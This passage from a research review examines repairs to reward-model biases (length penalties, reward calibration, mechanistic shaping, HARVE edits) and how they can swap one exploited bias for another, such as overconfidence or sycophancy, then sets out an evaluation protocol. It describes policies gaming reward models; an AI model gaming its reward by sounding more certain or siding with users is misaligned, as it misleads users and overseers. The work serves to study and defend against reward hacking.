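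It is less clear that the damage came from a bias in the reward model. At λ = 8, dropping a ten-token hedge raises the reward by 0.8 points through the penalty alone, so training would push the policy to sound more certain even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy, part of which could come from answers that no longer work through the question. Exempting hedges from the penalty would help separate these causes.

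A length penalty was also an odd choice for this reward model, because the same Skywork model already scored long correct maths solutions too low in tests by Fein and colleagues. The experiment shows that a common remedy can do serious harm, but it is a single case, and the penalty may have been the wrong remedy for this model's bias.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published repairs. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. On answers to everyday requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Within single prompts, however, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length correlation than before. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading. For one reward model,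 accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points. Mechanistic reward shaping did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

Another study in the same work looked for the correlations that substitution requires. It used 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, though it didn't measurably do so in the GRPO runs.

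Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairs and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed better answers after optimisation but didn't track the other biases. The survey shows that testing was incomplete, not that the repairs failed.

### Testing a reward model after a repair

The most important requirement is to optimise the same starting policy against both the original and the repaired reward model, using best-of-N or a short training run, and compare the answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the answers' true quality and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge should be independent of the reward model, since a judge with the same biases would rate the same bad answers highly. Because the outcome depends on the starting policy, they advise using at least two policies of different lineages.

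The comparison also has to allow for the scale of the scores. In the two-dimensional example, HARVE shortens the reward head from 5 to about 4.07. If all the scores shrank by the same proportion, the effect on KL-penalised training would be the same as raising β by about 23%, so the policy might hack less simply because it had less pressure to raise the reward. Researchers can report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the edit, or rescale the scores so that the standard deviations match.

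For HARVE, the test could use legal questions that aren't in RewardHackBench. Lawyers would judge the answers without knowing which head the policy had been trained on, and the researchers would count hedges and citations as well as words. A policy trained on the edited head might hedge settled law or leave out real cases, because the head penalises directions that hedging and citations helped to define. If quality fell, the researchers could repeat the test with weaker edits (lower values of α). If quality then improved at some lower strength, that would mean the original edit had gone too far, but a fall at every strength would suggest that the hacking directions also carried information the reward model needs.
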